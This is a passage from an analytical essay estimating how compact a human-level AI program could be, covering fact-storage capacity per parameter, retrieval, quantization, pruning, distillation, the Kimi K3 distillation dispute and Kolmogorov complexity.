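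Zhang and colleagues looked for one form of tuning, training on published test problems. They compared 90 models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025, with their scores on an older test. If models released after the competition had trained on its problems, they should do better on AIME than their older test scores predict. They did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The test covered only frontier models and one competition, so it can't rule out this kind of tuning in small models generally.

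Small models have also improved at tasks whose answers are harder to memorise, which counts against tuning as the whole explanation. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at its medium setting by 55 to 46 on an index of tasks that take many steps with tools, though developers can still train models for such tasks. The newer Qwen3.8 27B also stayed near the top of its size class when Artificial Analysis moved to harder tests. Its score fell from 52 to 20, but the median for comparable models on the harder tests was 11. Because the tests changed, the fall is not evidence that the first score was inflated.

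## Why facts take up space

Small models have caught up with large ones in mathematics, but they still do poorly at recalling facts. A procedure such as long multiplication covers many cases, while a fact such as a museum's founding year covers only one.

### What one fact costs

Li uses a founding year to show how much space a fact takes up. If an institution could date from any year between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities. Each bit can at best halve that number, and log2(500) is about 9, so identifying the year takes about 9 bits.

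No program, however clever, can greatly compress long lists of unrelated facts. If each of a thousand institutions could have been founded in any of 500 years, there are 500^1000 possible lists of founding years, and a file of k bits can take only 2^k different values. A file much shorter than 9,000 bits therefore can't distinguish all the possible lists, whatever program reads it. Regularities help a little. If nine in ten institutions date from after 1850, the average falls from 9 bits per institution to about 8, but those 8 bits must still be stored.

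### Two measurements of capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many parameters a network needs for each bit. (This is Yuanzhi Li, not the Bojie Li who wrote the recall test.) They invented people, so that they knew exactly how much there was to learn. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, which a program picked at random from fixed lists. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, a biography contains

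log2(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) = 47.6 bits,

plus a few more for the person's name.

They wrote these details into varied English sentences and trained networks similar to GPT-2 on only those sentences. The networks had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and the datasets covered 10,000 to 10 million people. A network's score counted only the words that carried information, such as a university's name, and not the stock phrases around them. The name added 8.2 bits to the score if the network gave it a probability of 1, and 7.2 bits if the network gave it a probability of one half.

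When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The networks' depth and width made little difference. When each fact appeared only 100 times, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter. The networks could also use most of what they had stored. After extra training on questions about half of the people in the training data, they could answer questions about the other half.

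Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced the knowledge a model could store, so an 8-bit parameter still held about 2 bits of knowledge. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. But Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters after training, and they suggest that good 4-bit models may need to be trained at the lower precision, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models, which they say ranged from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity figure comes from experiments on models with 100,000 to 20 million. The training data were strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carried 11 bits and each string 704, with no pattern to learn. As a model was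 given more strings, the amount it memorised rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters. Training at 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues count everything a network retains about strings that it only has to continue. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts attached to names, though their networks also had to use parameters to learn the sentences around those facts. The amount of training differed too. A set of random strings just large enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model would have been repeated more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 for the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would have helped their networks much, and neither experiment isolates the cause of the difference.

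The 2-bit figure is better for estimating the size of a useful system, because such a system has to answer questions and not just recite. Even 2 bits is probably too high for models trained on the web. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training text "junk", which consisted of biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared too rarely for the network to learn about them. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the network's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

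Both measurements also come from small networks. K3 has about 5,600 times as many parameters as the largest network in the biography experiments, so applying either measurement to K3 is a long extrapolation.

### Whether newer models store facts more compactly

Under the Densing Law, the number of parameters needed for a given ability halves about every 3.5 months. Li tested whether this holds for facts, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The test fits the models' recall scores to their sizes and release dates together:

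score = a + b × log10(parameters) + c × months

Here c is the monthly gain in score for models of the same size. Li puts b at 0.149, so doubling a model's parameters adds 0.149 × log10(2), or about 0.045, to its score. If the Densing Law held for facts, 3.5 months of progress would add the same amount, so c would be 0.0129, or about 15 percentage points a year. The measured gain was 0.0013 a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -0.0004 to 0.0033.

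Published scores on other tests show a similar contrast between facts and reasoning. Li calculated how fast these scores rose for open models of a fixed size.

| Test | Models | Gain per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro, academic questions with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU, academic questions | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

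The recall result rules out rapid compression of facts but is consistent with slow progress. At the top of the confidence interval, the number of parameters needed for a given recall score would halve about every 14 months.

The study has obvious weaknesses. It is a preprint with a single author, who used a coding agent for much of the work. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-ran the first version. They flagged 9.4 percent of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, and found that the code did not score models as the paper described. Li replied that agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before publication. Fixing the problems greatly changed the size estimates for closed models, but the result on facts held in every check. The monthly gain stayed within 0.004 of zero when Sturb and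 LawrenceC allowed for differences between developers and between model families, when they left out the reasoning versions, when they left out the models Li had used to sort the questions by difficulty, and under both scoring methods.

The revised version of the study scores refusals no better than wrong answers, so they could still hide real progress. But the first version, which favoured models that refuse by deducting points for wrong answers, also found no gain. The shortage of very large models means the finding mainly describes smaller ones, though the shortage matters less here than in estimating closed models.

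A flat trend also doesn't prove that better storage is impossible. Developers may see little profit in teaching models obscure facts, and the junk experiment suggests that ordinary training leaves much of a network's capacity for useful facts unused. The stronger reason to expect a limit is that an 8-bit parameter can hold at most 8 bits, so a network measured to store 2 bits in each one can improve by at most a factor of four.

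Facts also take up space in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters (the active parameters) for each token. Among the 41 such models that Li tested, total parameters explain 67 percent of the variation in recall scores, while active parameters explain 41 percent. In a controlled experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, a network with 32 experts in each layer used 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token, but its capacity per total parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary network.

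### What fills a large model

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall depends on both model size and how often a topic appears in the training text. Li's results suggest that each fact needs its own mentions. For places and institutions with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73 percent of the time but the founding year only 47 percent. People often write about a famous bridge without saying when it opened. Models recall journals' founding years unusually well, probably because references to journal articles include dates.

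Large models therefore store many facts that a person can be competent without knowing, though even the best models answer only about a quarter of Li's hardest questions.

The capacity figures let us estimate how much of this space one person's knowledge would take. If each parameter holds 2 bits of knowledge and takes 8 bits to store, the billion bits that Landauer estimated for human memory would need half a billion parameters, or 0.5 GB. Byrnes's first estimate for the cortex, roughly 100 billion bits, would need 50 billion parameters, or 50 GB. His later limit of 100 GB, or 800 billion bits, would need 400 billion parameters. The last two estimates are rougher than the first because they include skills, and nobody has measured how many bits of skill a parameter can hold.

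If K3 reached 2 bits per parameter, it would hold 5.6 trillion bits, which is 5,600 times Landauer's estimate and 7 times Byrnes's later limit. At a twentieth of that density, it would still hold 280 billion bits, nearly three times Byrnes's first estimate. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model with only 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. That comparison depends on their belief that 20.5 billion words of such text contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits a word. They did not measure this figure.

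The size of frontier models is therefore poor evidence for premise 1. These models are large at least partly because they know far more than any person, and a system could do a person's work without most of that knowledge. Nobody knows how K3's parameters divide between facts and skills, so it is uncertain how much smaller such a system could be. Li divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language, but does not estimate the shares.

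### Looking facts up

A system that can look up a founding year doesn't have to store it in its weights. The text of the English Wikipedia, about 4.5 billion words, takes up roughly 27 GB at six characters a word. That is less than a fiftieth of the size of K3's file, so a copy could be stored with the model and searched without an internet connection.

Looking facts up in a database can make the model smaller but the whole system larger. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites RETRO, a 2022 system from DeepMind, as evidence that a model with a large database can match a larger model without one. RETRO predicted text about as well as models with 25 times as many parameters. Its database held 2 trillion tokens, which would take up about 8 TB as plain text, far more than the weights of the models it matched.

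The index can take up more space than the text. The earlier method kNN-LM keeps a long list of numbers for every token to find similar passages. *MLP Memory* (2025) puts the size of this store at 40 TB for 5 billion tokens, or 8,000 bytes per token, compared with about four bytes for the token as text. *MLP Memory* replaces the store with a separate network of 1 billion parameters that imitates the search results and takes up 4 GB. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that network can hold less than one bit per token of the original text. This is too little to store the text word for word, so its answers must come from patterns and whichever facts it stored.

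An ordinary model memorises facts during training whether or not it will later be able to look them up. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this with limited memory language models, which get the answers to factual queries from a database during training. *KARLA* (2026) explains that the training procedure does not penalise errors in predicting these answers, so the network is not pushed to memorise them and learns to query the database instead.

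According to *Co-LMLM* (2026), the original design handles only facts that fit a form such as "subject, relation, object", depends on the exact wording of its queries, and uses extra tokens to write them. *Co-LMLM* is a newer version that replaces the written queries with lists of numbers. *KARLA* is meant for users who already have a database and want a model to answer from it. *KARLA* cites theoretical work which found that lookup beats memorisation when capacity is limited to about 2 bits per parameter.

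Looking things up takes time because the model has to read what it finds. The laptop that ran K3 at about 2.8 seconds per input token would need more than 45 minutes to read a 1,000-token passage, perhaps to learn a single 9-bit fact. Lookup therefore suits a small model that reads quickly much better than a huge one running from a drive.

### Karpathy's "cognitive core"

Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025) reports a post in which Andrej Karpathy describes models with a few billion parameters that would run all the time on every personal computer. A comment on the forum post *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* describes the aim as a model that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". According to the consultancy Global Advisors, Karpathy thinks one billion parameters might be enough. At 8 bits each, they would take up 1 GB.

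Part of his argument is that people's poor memory helps them think, because they can't memorise every example and so have to find the pattern. Morris and colleagues saw something similar when they trained networks on ordinary text. Each network mostly memorised the text until there was too much to fit within its capacity, then began to learn patterns that also helped it predict new text. This shows that having more data than a network can memorise encourages it to generalise, but not that a small network can learn every pattern a large one can.

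In a 2024 post that Willison reproduces, Karpathy explains why such a core does not exist yet. Ordinary training resembles a closed-book test on arbitrary internet passages, in which examples of good thinking are "entangled" with facts. He expects models to grow before they shrink, because it takes large models to rewrite the training data into a form that teaches thinking more directly.

The main objection to a tiny model that looks facts up instead of storing them is that reasoning may depend on stored facts. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke points out that people learn a technique from concrete examples and apply it many times before they can use it generally. If models also depend on such examples, a model that loses them will lose the technique too. He also cites Anthropic research in which larger models had more abstract concepts. A question about dogs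 activated only a pattern for "dog" in a small model, but a large one also had patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs such abstractions, and they need many parameters, a tiny model will reason badly no matter how many facts it can look up.

Looking up facts also requires knowing what to search for. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease can search for the patient's symptoms, but has to know which ones matter. Much of what people call judgement is stored knowledge of this kind, which they may use without being aware of it.

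Recent experiments support parts of both positions. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model that does well on MATH and GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, though it has memorised a narrower range of facts than models trained on trillions of tokens. The paper proposes joining a small reasoning model to a separate store of facts, but its model does not yet have one. Mathematics also favours a model that knows few facts, because a problem usually states the particular facts needed to solve it and the solver mainly needs general methods.

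*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) tests a store of methods instead of facts. Its system, Reasoning Memory, searches a collection of reasoning examples while the model works on a problem. This improved reasoning, which supports Goedecke's point that reasoning draws on stored knowledge, although here the knowledge was stored outside the model. Results were mixed for an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model that had probably already trained on similar examples, though lookup still improved its performance on competition mathematics and programming. Lookup seems to add less when a model has already learned the methods.

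Goedecke's objection is a strong argument against a core of one billion parameters, but a much weaker defence of premise 1. People reason with what they know, so even if reasoning requires all of that knowledge, it requires no more than a human brain has learned. On Byrnes's estimates, storing that much would take 50 to 400 billion parameters at 2 bits each, well below K3's 2.8 trillion. The objection could still justify a larger system if neural networks need to store many more examples than people do to learn the same skill. They are trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime, but nobody knows how much of it they must store to reason well.

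## Shrinking a trained model

Nobody has yet built a compact core of the kind Karpathy describes, but engineers routinely shrink existing models. Premise 4 is that they can't make a model much smaller without losing its ability. They can try in four ways: rounding the parameters more coarsely (quantization), deleting some of them (pruning), packing the file more tightly without changing any value (lossless compression), or training a smaller model on the large one's outputs (distillation).

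### Rounding to a shared grid

Suppose a model contains the five parameters in the table. A simple 4-bit scheme stores each parameter as a whole number from −7 to 7 and keeps one scale for the whole group. The largest parameter, ignoring signs, is 0.91, so the scale is 0.91 ÷ 7 = 0.13. The program divides each parameter by 0.13 and stores the nearest whole number. To use the parameter, it multiplies the stored number by 0.13. The last column shows a much coarser scheme that allows only −1, 0 and 1, with a scale of 0.91.

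| Original | Divided by 0.13 | Stored number | Restored from 4 bits | Restored from three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 4.77 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| −0.35 | −2.69 | −3 | −0.39 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| −0.91 | −7.00 | −7 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| 0.27 | 2.08 | 2 | 0.26 | 0 |

One unusually large parameter can make the rounding much less accurate for the rest of its group. If −0.91 were −9.1, the scale would be 1.3 and the other four parameters would all round to zero. Engineers therefore keep the groups small. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) gives 128 parameters as a typical group size, and Kimi K3 uses 32.

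Some methods work better than rounding each parameter to the nearest value. GPTQ, one of the most widely used, runs sample text through the model and looks for the rounding that changes each layer's output least. If rounding one parameter raises the output, GPTQ compensates by adjusting the parameters it has not yet rounded.

### Results at 8, 4 and 3 bits

At 8 bits per parameter, the loss of accuracy is negligible or small. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) found that 8-bit floating-point numbers preserved accuracy on every benchmark, often to within the margin of error. Simpler 8-bit whole numbers lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 percent per task, and 4-bit parameters did about as well as the 8-bit whole numbers.

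Models that reason at length could be more fragile, since a small error early on can spoil everything after it. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested this on small reasoning models from DeepSeek and called 4-bit parameters nearly lossless, though the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost 1.36 points. It classed 3 bits as risky. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) gives these scores for one reasoning model that GPTQ had rounded:

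| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 91.1 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| MATH | 93.2 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| AIME | 45.6 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| GPQA | 50.0 | 58.1 | 41.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 37.7 | 38.4 | 27.2 |
| Average output, thousands of tokens | 9.0 | 9.6 | 11.0 |

The rise on GPQA at 4 bits is probably chance, which gives an idea of how noisy these tests are. The losses at 3 bits are too large and consistent to be chance. They are concentrated on the hard tests, so someone who tested only school mathematics would think 3 bits was fine. The 3-bit model also wrote 22 percent more, which cancels some of the speed gained from its smaller file. The extra writing didn't help. When the researchers penalised certain tokens, the model's output shrank by 13 percent and its average score rose slightly.

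Programming tests show a similar pattern. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) found that in most cases 4-bit models wrote correct code as often as the originals. The significant changes appeared mainly on the hardest Python benchmark and depended on the quantization method. One method made both models in the study worse on that benchmark, while another made one of them better.

Rounding a trained model's weights to 4 bits may erase obscure facts, a loss that most benchmarks would miss. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, this rounding cut the number of facts a network could store by about two thirds.

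### Below two bits

In January 2025 the software company Unsloth reduced the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 from 720 GB to 131 GB, or about 1.6 bits per parameter. Unsloth allowed most of the parameters in the experts only three values, as in the last column of the example, and kept the more sensitive layers at 4 bits or more. When it rounded every layer to three values, the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote nonsense. The 131 GB version could program a simple game, but that demonstration doesn't measure what the model lost.

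Limiting each parameter to three values from the start of training works better than rounding the parameters afterward. Microsoft did this in 2025 with BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which has 2 billion parameters. The 1.58 in the name is log2(3), the number of bits needed to choose among three values. The training program keeps a precise copy of every parameter, because each adjustment is too small to change a rounded value. It rounds the copy each time it runs the network, so the network learns to work with rounded values. When training ends, it discards the precise copy. BitNet takes up about 0.4 GB, not counting its table of tokens. It averaged 54 percent on Microsoft's set of tests, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 55 percent and took up 2.6 GB at 16 bits.

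That is a sixfold saving at almost the same score, but BitNet is a new model, not a compressed version of an old one. It is also about a thousandth of K3's size, so three values may not be enough for a frontier model.

### Whether heavy training makes rounding more harmful

A model that has learned more from each parameter may have less precision to spare. Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, rounded more than 1,500 snapshots of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, taken at different points in training. They fitted the added loss with

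added loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 ÷ (N^0.226 × P^5.50),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits. According to this formula, ten times as much training text makes the damage 3.4 times as large, while ten times as many parameters reduce it by a factor of 1.7. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes it nearly five times as large.

They attribute this to how much the parameters change during training. Early on, the parameters change a lot between snapshots, so a small rounding error makes little difference. Late in training, they barely change, and the model comes to depend on digits that rounding removes.

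For a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, Ouyang and colleagues predict an added loss of 0.4 after 13 trillion training tokens, which would cut the typical probability of the correct token by a third. This looks too high, because when Wei Huang and colleagues used GPTQ in 2024 to round the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia text rose by only about 0.06. Ouyang and colleagues based their formula on model snapshots trained on at most 206 billion tokens, so the prediction extrapolates more than sixtyfold.

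Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues think the formula is wrong about the cause of the rounding error. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the error stayed fairly steady through most of 11 trillion tokens and then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. They also trained small models on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, and after the learning rate was reduced, the error was about the same regardless of the number of tokens. Averaging several versions of a model reduced the error.

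If they are right, developers can keep a heavily trained model's weights easy to round by changing the end of its training. Developers can also include the rounding in training, as Moonshot did with K3.

### Pruning

In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh set half the parameters of OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, to zero and found no loss in its ability to predict text. But Meta had trained OPT-175B on only about one token per parameter. The same method reduced the typical probability of the correct token from 17.6 to 13.9 percent on the first 7-billion-parameter Llama, which was trained on more than a hundred tokens per parameter.

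Deleting half of a model's parameters shrinks the file by less than half, because the file must also record where the remaining ones belong. This takes one bit per original parameter. A 16-bit model therefore shrinks to 8 + 1 = 9 bits per original parameter, but a 4-bit model shrinks only to 2 + 1 = 3. Rounding the 4-bit model's parameters to 3 bits would save as much.

Removing whole layers avoids this overhead. Andrey Gromov and colleagues did this in 2024, retraining the models a little afterwards, and found that some models kept most of their score on multiple-choice academic questions until nearly half the layers were gone. But the models' predictions of ordinary text got steadily worse as layers were removed, so a model can lose much of what it can do while its multiple-choice score stays flat.

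The experts are the most promising part of current models to cut. In 2025 Mike Lasby and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras ran sample text through Kimi K2 and a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, then deleted the half of the experts that contributed least to the output. The models wrote code and used tools almost as well as before. If the same method worked on K3, its file would shrink from 1.56 TB to about 0.84 TB. But coding is a narrow part of what these models can do, and an expert that contributes nothing to a programming task may hold facts about museums. Since factual recall scales with total parameters, deleting half of the experts probably deletes many facts.

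### Lossless compression

A program like zip shrinks a file by finding repetition, and can restore the file exactly. Weights files contain little repetition. The usual 16-bit format stores each parameter as one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its rough magnitude, and seven bits for its remaining digits. The sign and the digits are almost random, so a program can barely compress them. The exponents do repeat, because most parameters have similar magnitudes. Tianyi Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the eight exponent bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information. Their format, DFloat11, uses this to store each parameter in about 11 bits, which makes the file 30 percent smaller and leaves the model's outputs identical.

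Quantization has already removed most of the redundancy that lossless compression could remove from K3. Only about 0.11 TB of its file is in 16-bit numbers, so DFloat11 would save about 34 GB, or 2 percent of the total. If parameters follow a bell curve, a number on an evenly spaced 4-bit grid carries about 3.6 bits of information, so lossless compression could shrink the 4-bit numbers by at most about a tenth.

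### Distillation from probabilities and from answers

Distillation doesn't compress the original file. It trains a smaller network, the student, to imitate the large one, the teacher.

In ordinary training, the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" tells a model only that "Canberra" came next. A teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90 percent, Sydney 6 percent, Melbourne 1 percent and "banana" almost nothing. A student that has to match all these numbers also learns which mistakes are reasonable. For each token, training minimises

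loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student),

with the sum running over every possible next token.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google introduced this form of distillation in 2015. In one experiment, the student learned to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's probabilities without seeing a single 3. After the researchers corrected for how rarely it guessed 3, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. In another experiment, one speech-recognition network classified 58.9 percent of sound samples correctly, and ten such networks together classified 61.1 percent. A student trained by the ten, but the size of only one, reached 60.8 percent.

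Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities requires access to the teacher's raw output, which companies rarely give to outsiders. But anyone who can use a model can save its written answers and train a student on those as if they were ordinary text. Written answers carry far less information per token. K3 calculates about 160,000 probabilities at every step, but its written answer shows only which token it picked, which is at most about 17 bits.

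Training on written answers can still be very effective. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained six existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 answers, most of which were worked solutions by R1. The table shows four of these models, along with a Qwen model that DeepSeek improved by reinforcement learning, without a teacher.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
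| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| No teacher, 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter student clearly outscores the model of the same size that was trained on its own solutions, and comes within 10 points of its teacher, R1, which has 21 times as many parameters. The smaller students come close to R1 only on the easier tests. A 7-billion-parameter student gets 95 percent of R1's score on MATH-500 but 57 percent of its score on LiveCodeBench.

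### When a teacher helps

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They trained each student on its teacher's full probabilities and compared it with a model of the same size trained directly on text.

The student outperformed the directly trained model when a teacher already existed and training text or computation was limited. With enough text or computation, the directly trained model always caught up and usually overtook the student. If developers had to train a teacher just for this purpose, they got better results by using all the computation to train the small model directly. Larger students kept benefiting from a teacher up to larger amounts of training.

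Distillation never reached a lower loss than direct training could with ample resources, which is the important result for premise 4. A teacher model therefore reduces the resources needed to get good performance from a given number of parameters, but doesn't raise the limit on what those parameters can do. This applies to predicting text, and nobody has shown that it holds equally for reasoning.

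A better teacher can also produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues write the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a second term for how badly the student imitates the teacher. As the teacher improves, the first term falls. But the teacher's probabilities come to depend on distinctions that the student can't represent or learn, so the second term rises, eventually by more than the first falls. The teacher's size matters only through its loss, and the effect depends on how far that loss is below the loss the student could reach without a teacher.

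Developers can choose a teacher to suit the student. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposes that the student's size determines the best size for the teacher, and tests this on students made by pruning their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues found that when the compute used to train and run the teacher is included, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student, so distilling a frontier model directly into a tiny one is not the best use of the frontier model.

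### What students keep and lose

Rare facts transfer badly from a large model to a student trained on its written answers. The student can learn a museum's founding year only if one of those answers mentions it. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the students hardly improved on factual questions that the training answers didn't cover. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Training on more answers helped little, while starting from a larger model helped a lot.

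Long tasks are difficult because a student trained on finished solutions sees few of the situations that its own mistakes will create, and one mistake can derail everything that follows. Developers can reduce the problem by having the student attempt the task while the teacher scores every token it writes. Alibaba reported in 2025 that its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 55.0 on AIME 2024 after training on fixed teacher outputs, and 74.4 after further training with this method. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6 and took ten times as much computation.

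AIME problems are short compared with a week's work. For longer jobs with tools, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company found large gains from distillation in its own experiments, but gives no scores. It also says that the company's safeguards against misuse don't carry over to the student. Other kinds of robustness are harder to judge, since the benchmarks rarely test how a student handles misleading or badly worded requests. Busbridge and colleagues note that a student also inherits its teacher's biases, even when its training text has none.

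### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, to build K3. Moonshot had announced K3 six days earlier. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, Kratsios said that the government had information supporting the accusation and that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models without detection.

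He did not publish the information, and researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts also questioned whether Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities when the two launches were so close together. Anthropic published Fable's safety documentation on 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. That is very little time to build a model of 2.8 trillion parameters around Fable's answers, though Moonshot could have used them in the last stages of training.

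K3 sometimes calls itself Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 did this in a notable share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training text contained Claude's writing, but Moonshot could have collected that writing from the web, and the finding doesn't indicate that it came from Fable in particular.

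In September Anthropic said Moonshot was responsible for more than 23 million exchanges with Anthropic's models between May and July, and alleged that the company had trained on some of them. Anthropic named Opus in its account of the case but didn't mention Fable. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) still cited that denial in December.

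Anthropic alleges large-scale distillation of its models, but outsiders can't check its counts, and the specific claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable remains unproven. Even if Anthropic's figure is right, the exchanges could have supplied only a small part of K3's training text. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, 23 million exchanges contain 230 billion tokens, about 1.5 percent of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Training on them could have made K3 a good deal better at working through problems, but most of its knowledge must have come from other text.

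### How far one model can shrink

These methods can shrink a single model about fourfold while leaving its ability nearly unchanged. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4.25 makes the file 3.8 times smaller, and lossless compression might save another tenth. Moonshot published K3 mostly in 4-bit numbers, so its files already reflect most of this reduction. Deleting half the experts could raise the total reduction to seven- or eightfold, but the evidence that this preserves ability comes mainly from programming and tool use.

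The hundredfold reduction that Jaanus cites requires training a different, smaller model. DeepSeek-R1 would take up 1.34 TB at 16 bits, while its 32-billion-parameter student takes up 17 GB at 4.25 bits, nearly eighty times less. The student loses 3 to 9 points on the four tests in the table and perhaps another point from the rounding, and it probably also loses many of R1's facts. Qwen 3.8 27B, which came within a point of a DeepSeek model 63 times its size, is also a separately trained model. Rounding a file takes modest computing, but producing a strong small model takes a large amount of training, so someone who has only a copy of a frontier model and an ordinary computer can expect only the fourfold reduction from rounding.

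## How short an intelligent program could be in principle

Quantization, pruning and distillation all start from already trained models, so their limits are weak evidence about programs that nobody has written yet. But premise 4 can also mean that no possible program below some large size could do a person's work. Computer scientists have a measure for the shortest possible program, and one theorem about it does not set such a minimum for human-level ability, though it seems to at first. The human genome suggests that a program able to learn what people learn could take up less than a gigabyte.

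### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the data and then stops. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, because the short program "print 01 half a million times" produces them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of nearly a million bits, because there are far too few short programs to cover all the possible results. The first million binary digits of pi look as random as coin flips, but a program of a few hundred bytes can calculate them.

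The choice of programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. More seriously, no method can calculate K for all data. Someone who finds a 500-byte program that outputs a file knows that K is at most 4,000 bits, but can't rule out a smaller program by testing every shorter one, because some run forever and there is no general way to tell which. For the same reason, nobody can find the shortest human-level program by search, and any working system sets only an upper limit on that program's length.

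A weights file can be much larger than its Kolmogorov complexity. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random parameters. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives a rough figure of fewer than 50 million parameters for a network of this kind, or at most 100 MB at 16 bits each. A short program containing the rules, the training method and the starting value for the random numbers could regenerate the whole file, given hardware that repeats every calculation exactly and a great deal of computation. This doesn't work as well for a language model, because the program would also have to contain the training text. But premise 4 is about preserving an ability, and a program with the same ability need not reproduce the same file.

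### Perfect prediction in one line

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a general method for predicting the next symbol of any sequence. It uses every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far, x, and gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of program)

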